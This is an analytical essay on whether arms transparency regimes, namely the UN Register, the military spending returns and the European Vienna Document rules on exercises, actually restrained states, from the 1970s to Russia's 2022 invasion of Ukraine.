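In September, while campaigning for re-election at the manufacturer's plant, Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The Independent reported that the order could save nearly 6,000 jobs in Texas, a state Bush needed to win, and that China had warned it "would find it difficult to stay" in the talks if the sale went ahead. The United States had promised in 1982 not to exceed the recent level of its arms sales to Taiwan. The most it had sold in a year was $800 million, and this deal was worth nearly $6 billion. Two weeks after the announcement, China said it would skip the next meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms*. The talks had effectively collapsed by the autumn, according to Grimmett.

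The Taiwan sale ended talks that were already stuck. The same dispute over timing came back in 1996, when governments were negotiating a replacement for the Cold War controls on high-technology exports. Russia rejected a proposed rule requiring notice of an arms sale when the export licence was issued, and wanted to give notice only after completing the deal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Impasse in Vienna*.

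States report to the Register only after delivery, the timing China preferred. This helps to explain why exporters accepted the Register but not the more demanding alternative discussed in the talks. Wezeman writes that the guidelines from the talks contributed to the European Union's 1998 code of conduct on arms exports.

### Looking for a sale that an entry stopped

None of the reviews of the Register cited here names an exporter that cancelled or reduced a sale of major weapons because of an entry. The nearest case is the Dutch refusal to supply Egypt with cartridge links, which penalized a failure to report. Two web searches, one for statistical studies of the Register's effect on transfers and one for the political scientist James Lebovic's work on which states report, also found no estimate of that effect. This search was limited, and defence ministries' archives might contain unpublished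 cases. Carneiro also notes that scholars have written surprisingly little about the conventional arms trade. UNODA itself claims only that openness "may even encourage restraint".

The best-documented challenge to an entry in the UN Register concerned American F-16s for Taiwan, and it gave exporters a reason to report less but not to sell less. In 1997 China asked the UN to delete American entries for Taiwan from future reports (Chalmers and Greene 1997, *Developing the UN Register*). The United States still listed its 1997 deliveries, including 60 F-16s, in a footnote, and China stopped reporting. China had objected to the sale itself in 1992, but its protest at the UN was about the entry, and the deliveries went ahead. France delivered 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates to Taiwan in 1997, 62 per cent of its arms exports that year, and left them out of its return (Chalmers and Greene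 1999).

Returns also come too late to give warning of a war. Eritrea received six light jets from Italy in 1997. The UN published that year's returns on 2 September 1998, almost four months after Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war.

Disclosing a proposed arms sale in advance has sometimes stopped it. In the early 1990s US law required the government to notify Congress of arms sales worth more than $14 million and wait 30 days before formally offering the weapons. Congress had never managed to veto a sale under this law, but the Bush administration withdrew several proposals when it met determined opposition. Congress had also limited Saudi Arabia to 60 F-15 fighters in the 1980s and barred exports of the bomber version to the country. These constraints were real but fragile. Bush waived the Saudi limits in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Two years later Congress barely objected to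 selling Saudi Arabia 72 more F-15s, after the manufacturer lobbied hard about the jobs at stake.

Advance notice can also prompt a rival to buy. In March 1992 the United States sold Turkey 40 F-16s. By late August a Greek defence board had decided that Greece needed 40 of its own to counter them, and in September the Pentagon notified Congress of a sale of 40 to Greece. Greece would probably have learned of Turkey's purchase anyway, but it used accurate information about its neighbour to match that purchase.

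### Military spending after the budget cuts that never came

The spending return grew out of proposals to cut military budgets. The UN General Assembly had discussed cuts several times before 1970, but its members could not agree on what counted as military expenditure or how to compare and verify budgets. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed cuts again, and the General Assembly called on the Security Council's permanent members to reduce their military budgets by 10 per cent and spend part of the savings on aid to developing countries.

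Western governments did not trust the Soviet Union's published defence budget, so they could not tell whether Moscow had cut its real spending by a tenth. The UN General Assembly gave the technical problems to a group of experts. The 1977 *Report of the Intergovernmental Group of Budgetary Experts* still listed lower military spending and more aid as the group's goal. The group was trying to develop a way to measure military spending before anyone had agreed to cut it.

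The UN's standard form for reporting military spending followed in 1980. Within a few years, the General Assembly was justifying it mainly as a way to build openness and confidence. The form was designed to support the effort to reduce military budgets, which the UN dates to 1973–1989, and it is still in use 37 years after that effort ended.

The military spending return can hardly have caused the fall in spending after the Cold War. Only 20 to 25 states a year submitted one during the 1980s, and 30 to 35 during the 1990s. The number rose from fewer than 40 in 2000 to 61 in 2001, but by then world spending had begun to rise again.

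World military spending rose in 2025 for the eleventh year running, to $2.9 trillion, the highest level SIPRI has recorded and 2.5 per cent of world output. Growth slowed from 9.7 per cent in 2024 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because the United States cut its military aid. Europe's total grew by 14 per cent, although Germany, France, Italy and other European governments report their spending to the UN. NATO members have promised one another to spend more.

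The returns could have slowed the rise in spending only if someone used them to press for restraint, and even the UN relies heavily on other figures. The Secretary-General's September 2025 report warning about rising military spending drew extensively on SIPRI's data, according to SIPRI (2025). SIPRI uses the UN returns among its sources, so they may have contributed a little to the report indirectly.

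### Argentina and Chile

Argentina and Chile, which went well beyond the UN form, are the most promising case of openness about spending. They asked the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) to devise one method for measuring both their defence budgets, and they paid for the study. ECLAC worked on it from late 1999 to August 2001 and published the result as *A common standardized methodology for the measurement of defence spending* (2001), which compared the two countries' spending for 1995 to 1998.

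This avoided a weakness of the UN return, where each government may pick its form and use its own accounting practices. Chile, for instance, financed many of its arms purchases from a fixed share of the state copper company's export earnings, which a comparison of the two countries' ordinary defence budgets would have missed. An outside body could apply one set of rules to both countries, so that neither government chose the accounting to suit itself.

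It is much less clear that the study eased the rivalry, because most of the easing came before it. In December 1978 the two countries came close to war over islands in the Beagle Channel. The Vatican mediated, and they signed a peace treaty in 1984. They settled nearly all their remaining border disputes in 1991 and set up a joint security committee in 1995. By the time ECLAC began work, both were democracies with few remaining disputes.

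The purchases that followed are hard to interpret. Chile ordered ten new F-16s in 2002, so the comparison did not stop its modernization. Argentina did not place a similar order. That could mean Chile's openness had reassured it, but Argentina had defaulted on its debts in December 2001 and could not have afforded one. George and colleagues note that Argentina has since ordered combat aircraft from Denmark, more than 20 years after Chile's order.

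In July 2001, the presidents of Chile and Peru agreed to cooperate on security matters, and the two countries later discussed comparing their defence budgets. Peru proposed almost the same method that ECLAC had used for Argentina and Chile, but the attempt achieved little. The two countries still disagreed about their maritime border, a dispute that Peru took to the International Court of Justice in 2008. Since Chile took part both times and the method was nearly the same, the most likely explanation for the different outcomes is the state of relations beforehand.

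The evidence therefore favours the thaw as the cause and the study as one of its results. The study may still have helped keep the peace by giving both defence ministries agreed figures to use when a purchase caused alarm. The joint committee's minutes from the years of Chile's purchases could show whether anyone used them that way. In *Methodology for the comparison of military expenditures* (2005), ECLAC and other UN bodies examined whether the method would suit other countries.

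### Effects in parliaments and the press

Reporting may have had more effect within countries than between them. Chalmers and Greene wrote in 1997 that many countries had not considered arms transfers a legitimate subject for public questions, and that the Register had given civilian officials and members of parliament in several countries leverage to demand more information about military purchases. In 1999 they added that this had been important in many countries in Latin America, South and South-East Asia, Europe and the former Soviet Union.

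They describe more disclosure, not fewer weapons, and do not name a purchase that a parliament reduced or refused. They also expected parliaments and campaigners to resist any government that tried to stop reporting. But in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the regions where they saw the benefits, most of the reporting states had stopped by 2013. If parliaments there had come to depend on the returns, they would probably have resisted more.

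Openness at home can also shrink quickly, even in a country with strong traditions of it. George and colleagues found that secrecy around US arms exports to Ukraine increased notably in 2025, which made the deliveries hard to estimate.

The Kenyan tanks are the clearest example of reported figures being used in a public argument, but even in that case there is no evidence that the argument changed what Kenya bought or passed on to others.

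### How a study could detect an effect

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute effects of the end of the Cold War to the Register. Comparing reporting states with the rest would introduce a selection effect, because states chose whether to report and the two groups may have differed already. A better study would compare the change in purchases among states that began to report with the change among similar states that did not, over the same years.

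Data exist to test whether reporting changed arms exports. Comola (2009), in *Democracies, Politics and Arms Supply*, used figures for 1975 to 2004 to estimate how political changes in democracies affect their arms exports. Her results suggest that democracies export more under right-wing leaders. The data cover 17 years before the Register's first reporting year and 13 years from then on, so a researcher could add reporting to a similar model. Effects on arms sales can be measured, since arms embargoes between 1981 and 2004 were found to reduce, on average, the exports of the states that imposed them.

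The trouble is that arms purchases swing wildly. Poland's imports rose by 852 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, while South Korea's fell by 54 per cent. For a basic comparison of two equal groups, the number of states needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is how widely the changes in states' purchases vary and *d* is the size of the effect, both on a logarithmic scale. The 2.8 reflects the usual standards of a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect where none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Among the 40 largest importers that George and colleagues list, leaving out Ukraine, *s* is about 1.03. If reporting halved a state's imports, 35 states in each group would be enough to detect the effect. If it cut them by a fifth, the study would need more than 330 in each group, and the UN has only 193 members. Using many years of data and accounting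 for wars and incomes would lower these numbers, but a study could still easily miss a modest effect. The lack of a measured effect is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

The study should also count weapons from every source, because China's falling imports would otherwise look like restraint. It should date purchases by when governments ordered the weapons, not when they arrived.

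A change in the reporting rules would help with the selection effect, because it applies to every reporting state at once. After the 2003 review lowered the artillery threshold from 100 to 75 mm, a complete return had to include smaller guns as well as the larger ones already covered. If having to declare a weapon deters buyers, purchases of guns between 75 and 100 mm should have fallen relative to purchases of larger ones. Testing this would require figures for the smaller guns from before 2003, which the Register did not collect, and the comparison would miss any reassurance that led states to buy less of everything.

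Statistics would still leave the reasons for a purchase unclear. Defence ministries write papers explaining, for example, why they want 40 aircraft and not 60. If a few medium-sized importers opened their papers from the 1990s, historians could check whether officials ever mentioned that the UN would publish the number bought.

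## Whether the European rules changed how armies exercised, 1975 to 2013

States report arms purchases only after the weapons arrive, but the European rules required them to announce large exercises in advance and say how many troops would take part. From 1987, rival states could also send inspectors. A general who did not want foreign officers watching could keep an exercise below the size threshold in the rules. The number of troops that armies sent on exercises is therefore the best place to look for evidence that any of the three regimes constrained states.

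### How the rules tightened

Neither bloc meant the first rules, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, to hold its armies back. Neutral states were the rules' main champions, and the superpowers did not really welcome them, according to Darilek (1998). When other governments proposed 60 days' notice of major manoeuvres, the Soviet Union offered five, according to a secret 1977 paper from the US State Department (2014). They settled on 21. Both superpowers wanted the measures to be voluntary. The Western allies had also decided against anything that would limit military activity, and they made sure that the measures would not hamper their own reinforcement exercises, according to NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979).

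Later agreements called for much more. This table follows *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski 2004), SIPRI's history of the rules.

| Agreement | Exercises to announce | Notice | Inspections a state must accept | Largest exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki 1975 | over 25,000 troops | 21 days | none | no limit |
| Stockholm 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | 3 a year | over 40,000 troops: announce by 15 November of the previous year; over 75,000: by 15 November two years before |
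| Vienna 1990 | as in 1986 | 42 days | 3 a year | 40,000 or more: announce by 15 November two years before |
| Vienna 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | 3 a year | one over 40,000 every two years; six of 13,000–40,000 a year |
| Vienna 1999 | as in 1992, or 500 armoured vehicles or 250 guns | 42 days | 3 a year | one over 40,000 every three years; six over 13,000 a year |

The 2011 version kept the 1999 thresholds for giving notice. The limits in the last two rows apply to each state separately.

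Sources differ on how much notice the Stockholm rule required for exercises above 75,000 troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported two years, while *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (Blackwill and Legro, 1989) gives 13 months. Both are roughly right, because the notice period depended on the date of the exercise. By 15 November 1987, a state had to announce any such exercise it planned for 1989, which could be 13.5 to 25.5 months away.

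The Stockholm inspections were the biggest change, because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to let foreign officers inspect its army without a right to refuse. A government had 24 hours to answer a request. Up to four inspectors could begin work within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours. A state could turn them away only in circumstances beyond its control, or if it had already accepted three inspections, or one from the same country, that year.

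The rules also had a large exemption for snap exercises, which commanders order without warning the troops. Governments had to announce these only when they began. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, went too far in concluding that no state could now mass forces "for whatever purpose" without prompt accountability and inspection, because a state could mass them first and announce it the same day.

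### The Helsinki years and Zapad-81

By Blackwill and Legro's count, NATO countries announced 69 exercises under the Helsinki rules and Warsaw Pact countries announced 28. Most of the difference comes from voluntary notices of exercises below the 25,000-troop threshold, of which NATO countries gave 36 and Pact countries four. Above the threshold, NATO countries announced 33 exercises and Pact countries 24.

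In an early 1979 study, NATO accepted that both sides had so far announced every exercise above the threshold, but it criticised the quality of Eastern disclosure. Eastern notices gave much less detail, and Hungary announced one smaller exercise a day ahead and another on the day it began. Western observers at Warsaw Pact manoeuvres often had only a few hours on the ground, and their hosts showed them demonstrations instead of the real exercise. Until the second half of 1977, the Pact's members turned down every invitation to watch NATO manoeuvres.

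In spring 1981, while the Solidarity trade union was challenging Poland's Communist government, four Warsaw Pact armies held an exercise called Soyuz-81 on Polish territory. They gave no notice, saying that fewer than 25,000 troops were taking part. From 4 to 12 September the Soviet Union held Zapad-81 ("West-81") in the west of its territory. Under the Final Act, its notice should have given the exercise's name, purpose, area and dates, and the number and type of troops. According to Lachowski, the notice left out the name and the number of troops, and defined the area so loosely that it covered a zone about as large as Poland.

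Soviet press reports suggested that about 100,000 troops took part, four times the threshold. The British government told the House of Lords that Moscow had invited no observers and had given no further details when Western governments asked (Hansard, 1982). NATO (1981) called the manoeuvres in and around Poland an implicit violation of the Final Act, but it was referring to the promises not to threaten force or interfere in other states' affairs, not to the rules on exercises. Those rules were too weak to settle the matter, because inviting observers was optional and so, in the end, were the other provisions. Lachowski judges that the rules had almost no effect on Soviet conduct.

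Western governments also left out some exercises. NATO's Able Archer exercises rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, but they trained headquarters staff and put few troops in the field, so a rule that counted troops did not cover them. According to the blog Unredacted (2014), a proposed press release described the 1977 exercise simply as a command-post exercise. The blog argues that notifying Moscow of the 1983 exercise would have made anyone there less likely to mistake it for a real attack.

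### The first year of the Stockholm rules

In late August 1987 American officers carried out the first inspection, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. That autumn, Warsaw Pact officers observed NATO exercises. Frank, a Czechoslovak major general, reported on their visits in *Zkušenosti z výsledků účasti československých pozorovatelů na cvičeních NATO* ("Lessons from the participation of Czechoslovak observers in NATO exercises", 1988).

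Frank complained that the French let the observers into no command post and briefed them on a field track from a blank road map spread out on a car. On some days of the same exercise, 25 to 30 observers spent three or four hours in transport helicopters, taking turns at about eight side windows. The West Germans were more open and received observers at the headquarters of nearly every division and brigade taking part. Frank concluded that Western armies had hidden whatever they wanted to hide, but that well-prepared observers could still do their job and that none of the exercises was threatening in itself. Because he was otherwise looking for faults, these last two judgments are fairly good evidence that observation worked.

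The total worried him more. In September and October 1987 NATO had almost 250,000 troops and 2,700 tanks exercising near the borders of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. This broke no rule, because the thresholds applied to each exercise separately. Certain Strike, which a NATO army group ran with an American corps and Dutch and West German units, had 78,000 troops. That was also allowed, because the transitional rules in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) let a state exceed 75,000 in 1987 if it had listed the exercise by 15 December 1986.

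Frank's main charge was that NATO countries had redesigned their training to avoid giving notice. Exercises on their European territory that met the new criteria fell from 30 in 1986 to 17 in the plans for 1987. (He calls this a cut of more than half, but it is 43 per cent.) He gives several examples:

- West Germany held most of its divisional exercises at 10,000 to 12,000 troops. Only four were to exceed 13,000, compared with seven the year before.
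- The United States, West Germany, Britain and France reduced exercises during the year after they had announced them.
- Neutral Switzerland cut all its planned exercises to below the threshold.
- West Germany, the United States and Italy held three alerts with well over 13,000 troops, using the exemption for snap exercises. Frank concedes that they announced these correctly.

Frank was an officer of the opposing alliance with an interest in showing that NATO cheated, and he quotes no Western planning document. Some of his cases have other explanations. Italy stopped exercising whole divisions because it was abolishing divisions, and the Dutch and Belgians may have halved the number of their corps exercises to save money. But the West German figures are specific, and they bunch just below 13,000, as one would expect if planners had the threshold in mind.

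The Soviet Union may also have sized some exercises to avoid the notification rules. In 1989 it said it would cut some of its autumn exercises in Eastern Europe to 13,000 troops or fewer. It gave its troop withdrawals as the reason, but 13,000 was the notification threshold.

If Frank is right, this is the clearest change in military conduct that any of the three regimes produced. It happened two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and an army trying only to save money had no reason to stop at 12,000. The motive was to avoid disclosure, which was not what the diplomats in Stockholm wanted. Still, a neighbour afraid of surprise attack is safer beside an exercise of 12,000 troops than beside one of 20,000.

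By contrast, the Warsaw Pact announced more exercises, going from about two and a half a year under Helsinki to 25 in 1987. Blackwill and Legro suggest that the Pact had been holding many unannounced exercises of between 13,000 and 25,000 troops, or that Moscow wanted to look open. American officials told them of some evidence that the Pact had combined unrelated activities to make them large enough to announce.

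### Why the number of large exercises collapsed

Lachowski counted the exercises that were large enough to require notice and that states actually held.

| Year | All states | Warsaw Pact and its former members | NATO | Neutral states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 48 | 25 | 21 | 2 |
| 1988 | 39 | 22 | 14 | 3 |
| 1989 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| 1990 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1991 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1992–95 (four years) | 23 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
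| 1996–99 (four years) | 18 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2000–03 (four years) | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Large exercises fell by about 90 per cent in four years, mostly for reasons other than the rules. In 1990 states cancelled or scaled back 17 of the 21 major exercises they had announced, as Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union planned four for 1991, but shrank three to below the threshold and cancelled the fourth. The Warsaw Pact's military structures ceased to exist in March 1991, and its former members had little money for manoeuvres. NATO cut its largest exercise of that year from a planned 42,850 troops to 28,400.

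The cause of the 44 per cent fall between 1987 and 1989 is harder to identify. The fall came before the Berlin Wall opened, but relations were already improving. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised large cuts in the forces facing NATO. West Germans were also losing patience with exercises near their homes, especially after a crash at an air show in August 1988 killed spectators and three long ground exercises followed in the same region.

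The West German army planned to cut its exercises of a brigade (about 5,000 troops) or more from 21 in 1987 to fewer than ten in 1990. Most exercises of that size needed no notice under the Stockholm rules. Planners trying to avoid the rules would have cut exercises above 13,000 troops and kept the smaller ones, so public irritation and the milder political climate explain the cut better than the rules do.

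Another reason was that American commanders expected to "train smarter" by putting headquarters in the field and simulating most of the soldiers on computers. The army lost some practice in moving, housing and feeding large numbers of people, but it did less damage to German farmland.

In 1992 the threshold for announcing exercises fell from 13,000 troops to 9,000. If armies had been hiding many exercises just below the old threshold, the number of notifiable exercises should have risen. Lachowski counted 11 in 1991 and 1992 under the old threshold and 12 in 1993 and 1994 under the new one. Either few exercises of that size were left by then or planners had moved below 9,000 as well. Both explanations fit the counts, but the first is more likely, since armies were shrinking and hardly anyone feared a surprise attack.

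The evidence suggests that the rules made some exercises smaller in 1987 and perhaps 1988, and that politics and money caused most of the rest of the decline. Lachowski's list of causes for the long decline includes the better political climate, new strategies, smaller armies and budgets, and environmental concerns, but not the rules.

### Limits that came after the need for them

Rules on giving notice of exercises came first, and limits on their number arrived only in 1992. Before then, each side had favoured limits that would hurt the other. The Soviet Union had proposed a ban on exercises above 40,000 to 50,000 troops since 1979, when NATO held most of the exercises of that size. In March 1989 four of its allies suggested allowing no more than two exercises above 25,000 troops a year on the territory of any state. Blackwill and Legro calculated that this would have ruled out seven of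 NATO's 12 such exercises in 1987 and 1988 and none of the Warsaw Pact's, because NATO trained mainly in West Germany, while the Pact could spread its exercises over four countries.

By the time governments accepted limits on large exercises, hardly any of them wanted to hold such exercises. This is the pattern Downs and colleagues describe, in which states readily keep commitments that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The limits might still have mattered if a government had later wanted to return to exercises on the scale of Zapad-81.

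Armies were learning to do more with smaller forces, but the thresholds for announcing exercises did not change. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed lowering the threshold to 5,000 troops or 150 tanks, but the other states did not agree. By 2012 the states could agree only to encourage each other to announce their most significant exercise below the thresholds, a measure Russia had proposed (Shakirov 2019, *The Future of the Vienna Document*).

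The old question about large Russian exercises resurfaced in June 1999, when Russia held Zapad-99, with a scenario in which NATO attacked Belarus and Kaliningrad. Up to 50,000 troops from five military districts reportedly took part. Germany asked for an explanation under the Vienna Document, and Russia answered that the exercise had not reached the threshold for notification. Dunay (2017), in *Arms Control Arrangements under the Aegis of the OSCE*, describes how governments have long made such answers possible by placing troops under several commands, so that no single part of an exercise crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether Russia did this in 1999.

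Inspectors could not always settle such questions either. In 2000 Uzbekistan turned down two American inspections, the second partly because Italy had inspected it ten days earlier. Tajikistan refused a Spanish team and Moldova a German one. More generally, states used up one another's inspection quotas in the first months of the year. The rules allowed a government that had received three teams by spring to refuse all others until January, including in autumn, when NATO had traditionally held most of its exercises.

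### Smaller exercises and the one that never happened

Nobody has shown that armies trained less because of the rules. Blackwill and Legro could not tell how many exercises the Warsaw Pact held below 13,000 troops. A Soviet division had only 11,500 to 12,500, so a whole division could exercise unannounced. In 1989 the chief of the Soviet General Staff said that his army was holding fewer major exercises and spending more time training smaller units. Frank reported the same shift in NATO. The rules may have moved training to smaller formations without reducing it. That would still make a surprise attack harder to disguise but would leave armies just as ready to fight.

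Alyson Bailes, then SIPRI's director, made the boldest claim for the rules in the preface to Lachowski's book, writing that they had helped to ensure "a militarily uneventful end to the Soviet Union" and its alliance. The Soviet Union had used manoeuvres to prepare its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and to put pressure on Poland in 1980–81, but it did nothing similar when its allies' governments fell in 1989. By then an exercise like Zapad-81, without long notice or observers, would have broken the Stockholm rules unless Moscow had called it an alert, and any NATO or neutral government could have asked to inspect it.

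The rules made intimidation of that kind more awkward. But Gorbachev was already withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe and had little wish to use force there, so he may never have considered such an exercise. Soviet records from 1989 could show whether any general proposed one, and whether anyone objected that the rules forbade it.

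## How the Vienna Document fared in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and war followed in eastern Ukraine. Governments again had to worry about an attack disguised as an exercise, the danger that the Stockholm rules of 1986 addressed. In the early 1990s hardly any state had wanted to hold the exercises that the rules covered, but Russia now did, and it had reasons to keep foreign officers away.

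### Large exercises that looked small on paper

The thresholds in the 2011 version, 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observers, count only troops who take part in a single activity under a single operational command. Schaller (2018), in *Back to the Future?*, lists four ways to hold a larger exercise without meeting either threshold:

- split it into smaller parts;
- call it a snap exercise;
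- use formations outside the rules, such as paramilitary forces or the land units of a navy;
- hold it on the border of the area that the rules cover.

NATO governments mainly accused Russia of the first two. According to Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, they argued that Russia often split large exercises into regular and snap exercises, each below 13,000 troops, to avoid having to invite observers. The figures could differ widely, as they did for the Zapad exercises, which Russia and Belarus hold every four years.

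| Exercise | Size declared to other states | Other figure | Source of the other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad-2017 | 12,700 | over 100,000 | Germany's defence minister |
| Zapad-2021 | 6,400 | about 200,000 | senior Russian officials |
| Zapad-2025 | about 7,000 (in Belarus) | 100,000 | President Vladimir Putin |

The 2017 figures are the weakest evidence, because the larger one came from a NATO government and Moscow rejected it. In 2021 both figures came from Russia. OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021), the journal of a meeting that October, records the US delegation's complaint that Russia had told other states no more than 6,400 troops would train under a single command, while its officials spoke publicly of about 200,000. The delegation said that when governments asked how Russia had arrived at the lower number, it told them to read the Vienna Document.

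Both numbers may have been correct. The higher one presumably covered everyone who took part anywhere, and the lower one only the troops that Russia thought the rules required it to count. If so, Russia broke no rule, and its neighbours learned almost nothing through the rules about an exercise held five months before the invasion. In 1987, if the Czechoslovak general Frank was right, West German planners had kept exercises below the threshold by sending fewer troops. Neighbours could take some comfort from exercises that were actually smaller, but not from a lower reported count.

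Russia defended its snap exercises as surprise tests of readiness that would lose value if other countries were told about them, according to *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023). This is a fair account of why the exemption exists, and Western armies had used it too, but an army preparing a surprise attack would give the same explanation.

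### Russia's complaints and the failure to update the rules

Moscow complained in turn about NATO's forces and exercises near its borders. In March 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, who led Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, said it had learned from the press about Orion-23, a large multinational exercise in France.

Either side can hold a large exercise without announcing it and still comply with the Vienna Document. Graef (2025) explains in *From crisis to strategy* that the rules are designed for exercises in one country, and only the host has to give notice. Many exercises now cross borders and involve several NATO members, or Russia and Belarus together. The part inside a single country often stays below the notification thresholds, which Graef says is deliberate. Since 2005, most notices have been voluntary or given under the 2012 decision on smaller exercises.

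Governments knew about these gaps. They had agreed to reissue the Vienna Document every five years, but failed to do so in 2016 and again in October 2021. They have proposed more than 100 amendments since 2011 and adopted four minor ones. Russia refused to discuss the main package, which 34 states put forward in 2019. The package would have lowered the thresholds, given other states a real-time view of snap exercises and allowed an extra inspection when a state raised concerns about unusual activity.

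At the October 2021 meeting, the Russian delegation argued that the rule on reissuing the Vienna Document was a recommendation, not an obligation. It said a new edition would falsely signal that all was well, and that it saw no prospect of modernization until NATO gave up its policy of "containment". It added that measures like those in the document had developed most when governments were cooperating.

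The history of the rules partly contradicts that last argument. Graef recalls that the Madrid talks of 1980–83 nearly broke down over martial law in Poland, but still produced the mandate for the Stockholm conference, which agreed on the first inspections. Russia had a better case on who was to blame for the delay. Its delegation said that a group of states had resisted modernization for ten years, and Schaller also writes that NATO countries lacked the political will at first, and that Russia lacked it later.

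### What Ukraine asked and who replied

Under the clause on unusual military activity, a government that is asked for an explanation has 48 hours to reply.

In 2014 Ukraine made unusual use of this part of the Vienna Document. In another news report, *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, Rosa Hernández (2023) says that Ukraine asked the OSCE to send unarmed military and civilian personnel, starting in Odesa, to dispel concerns about military activity in the country. Ukraine could admit the team to the territory it controlled, but the forces in Crimea, where the activity that caused the alarm was taking place, refused to let the team in.

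In 2021 and 2022 Ukraine and the Baltic states put their questions directly to Russia and Belarus.

| Date | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Ukraine asks Russia to explain its build-up near the border and in Crimea, and calls a meeting of all OSCE states | Russia gives no substantive answer, says it has no duty to give one, and reportedly stays away |
| May 2021 | Switzerland inspects parts of the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, near Ukraine | Russia accepts |
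| January 2022 | Latvia asks to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions | Russia refuses, citing Covid-19 |
| 9 February 2022 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ask Belarus about Allied Resolve, its coming exercise with Russia | Belarus says the exercise is below the reporting threshold |
| 11 February 2022 | Ukraine asks Russia about its troops near the border and in Crimea | Russia misses the 48-hour deadline |
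| 15 February 2022 | OSCE consultation meeting | Russia does not attend |
| 18 February 2022 | Joint meeting of the OSCE's two main decision-making bodies | Russia does not attend |

By the last meeting Russia had about 190,000 troops around Ukraine, in Belarus, Crimea and Russia itself. They attacked on 24 February, 13 days after Ukraine's request.

Belarus was more cooperative than Russia. Estonian officials called its answer insufficient, but on 14 February Belarus and Ukraine agreed that each could send observers to the other's exercises. Ten days later, Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory.

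### Whether the rules restrained Russia

There is little sign that the Vienna Document constrained Russia. The strongest possible example is from April 2021, when Russia ordered a partial pullback within two weeks of Ukraine's request. But Russia had ignored the request, and Davis does not connect the two events. The Swiss inspection took place in May, so it cannot have caused the April order. In November Russia again sent thousands of troops to the border.

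The Swiss visit shows that, in a tense spring, Russia still let foreign officers into regions next to Ukraine. That was a concession, though outsiders cannot tell how much the officers saw, because only OSCE states may read their report. In January 2022, when such access would have been most useful to others, Russia stopped accepting any inspections or evaluation visits after refusing a request from Latvia.

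Russia chose to refuse transparency under the Vienna Document, though a defender of the regime might say that it at least made refusal embarrassing. Any embarrassment was trivial compared with the sanctions and the war that Russia was prepared to accept.

### Whether the refusals gave useful warning

Davis judges that the Vienna Document made it possible to draw critical attention to the build-up, although it could not reverse it or prevent the attack. Rosa-Hernández agrees that the document made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out Russia in public. Both claims are about publicity, and it is harder to say whether anyone learned something from the procedure, because information on the number and position of the troops came from other sources. Satellite images of the deployment in Belarus appeared in the press by 6 February, and the estimate of 190,000 troops was American.

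Russia's intention remained uncertain. Its officials denied any threat, and according to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, Putin assured him on 8 February that Russia would not worsen the crisis. Governments disagreed about the danger. A refusal to answer should have changed their assessments, but how much depends on how often Russia refused when it was not planning to invade.

Say a government put the chance of an invasion at 30 per cent. Russia had boycotted a meeting in April 2021 and not invaded that year, so suppose it would skip one with a probability of 95 per cent if it planned to attack and 90 per cent if it did not. After the boycott, the chance of an invasion is

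0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 31 per cent

The boycott gives the government almost no evidence about whether Russia plans to attack. Now suppose that Russia would stop all inspections with a probability of 95 per cent if it planned to attack but only 40 per cent if it did not. The same calculation then puts the probability that Russia plans to attack at 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases follows from the record, since Russia had accepted an inspection eight months earlier. The end of inspections was the better warning, and it came about a month before the invasion.

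The pandemic made this signal less clear by giving Russia an innocent reason, which is why the invented figure is as high as 40 per cent. Latvia's defence ministry replied that Covid-19 had not stopped Russia from moving large numbers of troops at the same time. This was a good reply, and anyone could check it against the satellite images.

So the Vienna Document's procedures gave some useful warning, mostly to governments that gathered little intelligence of their own. Cabinet papers would be better evidence than this reasoning, but most of the relevant ones from early 2022 are still secret.

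### Outdated rules or a determined violator

Critics say the rules were out of date and failed when Europe needed them. The thresholds reflect the armies of the early 1990s. The rules do not cover drones, and the condition that an exercise be under a single operational command encourages governments to split exercises up. Schaller proposed deleting that condition. The US delegation argued in October 2021 that the 34-state package would have allowed an extra inspection during the spring crisis, which would have helped ease tensions.

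The other view is that a government that has decided on war will get around any rules. Davis quotes a study of the crises in Georgia and Ukraine, which found that states seeking war tend to comply less fully, reduce transparency and hide their intentions behind disinformation. No confidence-building measure provides a way to force such a state to comply.

Each view fits a different part of the record. Outdated rules cannot explain Russia's conduct in February 2022, because the existing rules already required it to answer Ukraine within 48 hours, and it did not. It had also refused an inspection by Latvia. If other states had been entitled to more inspections, Russia would probably have refused those too.

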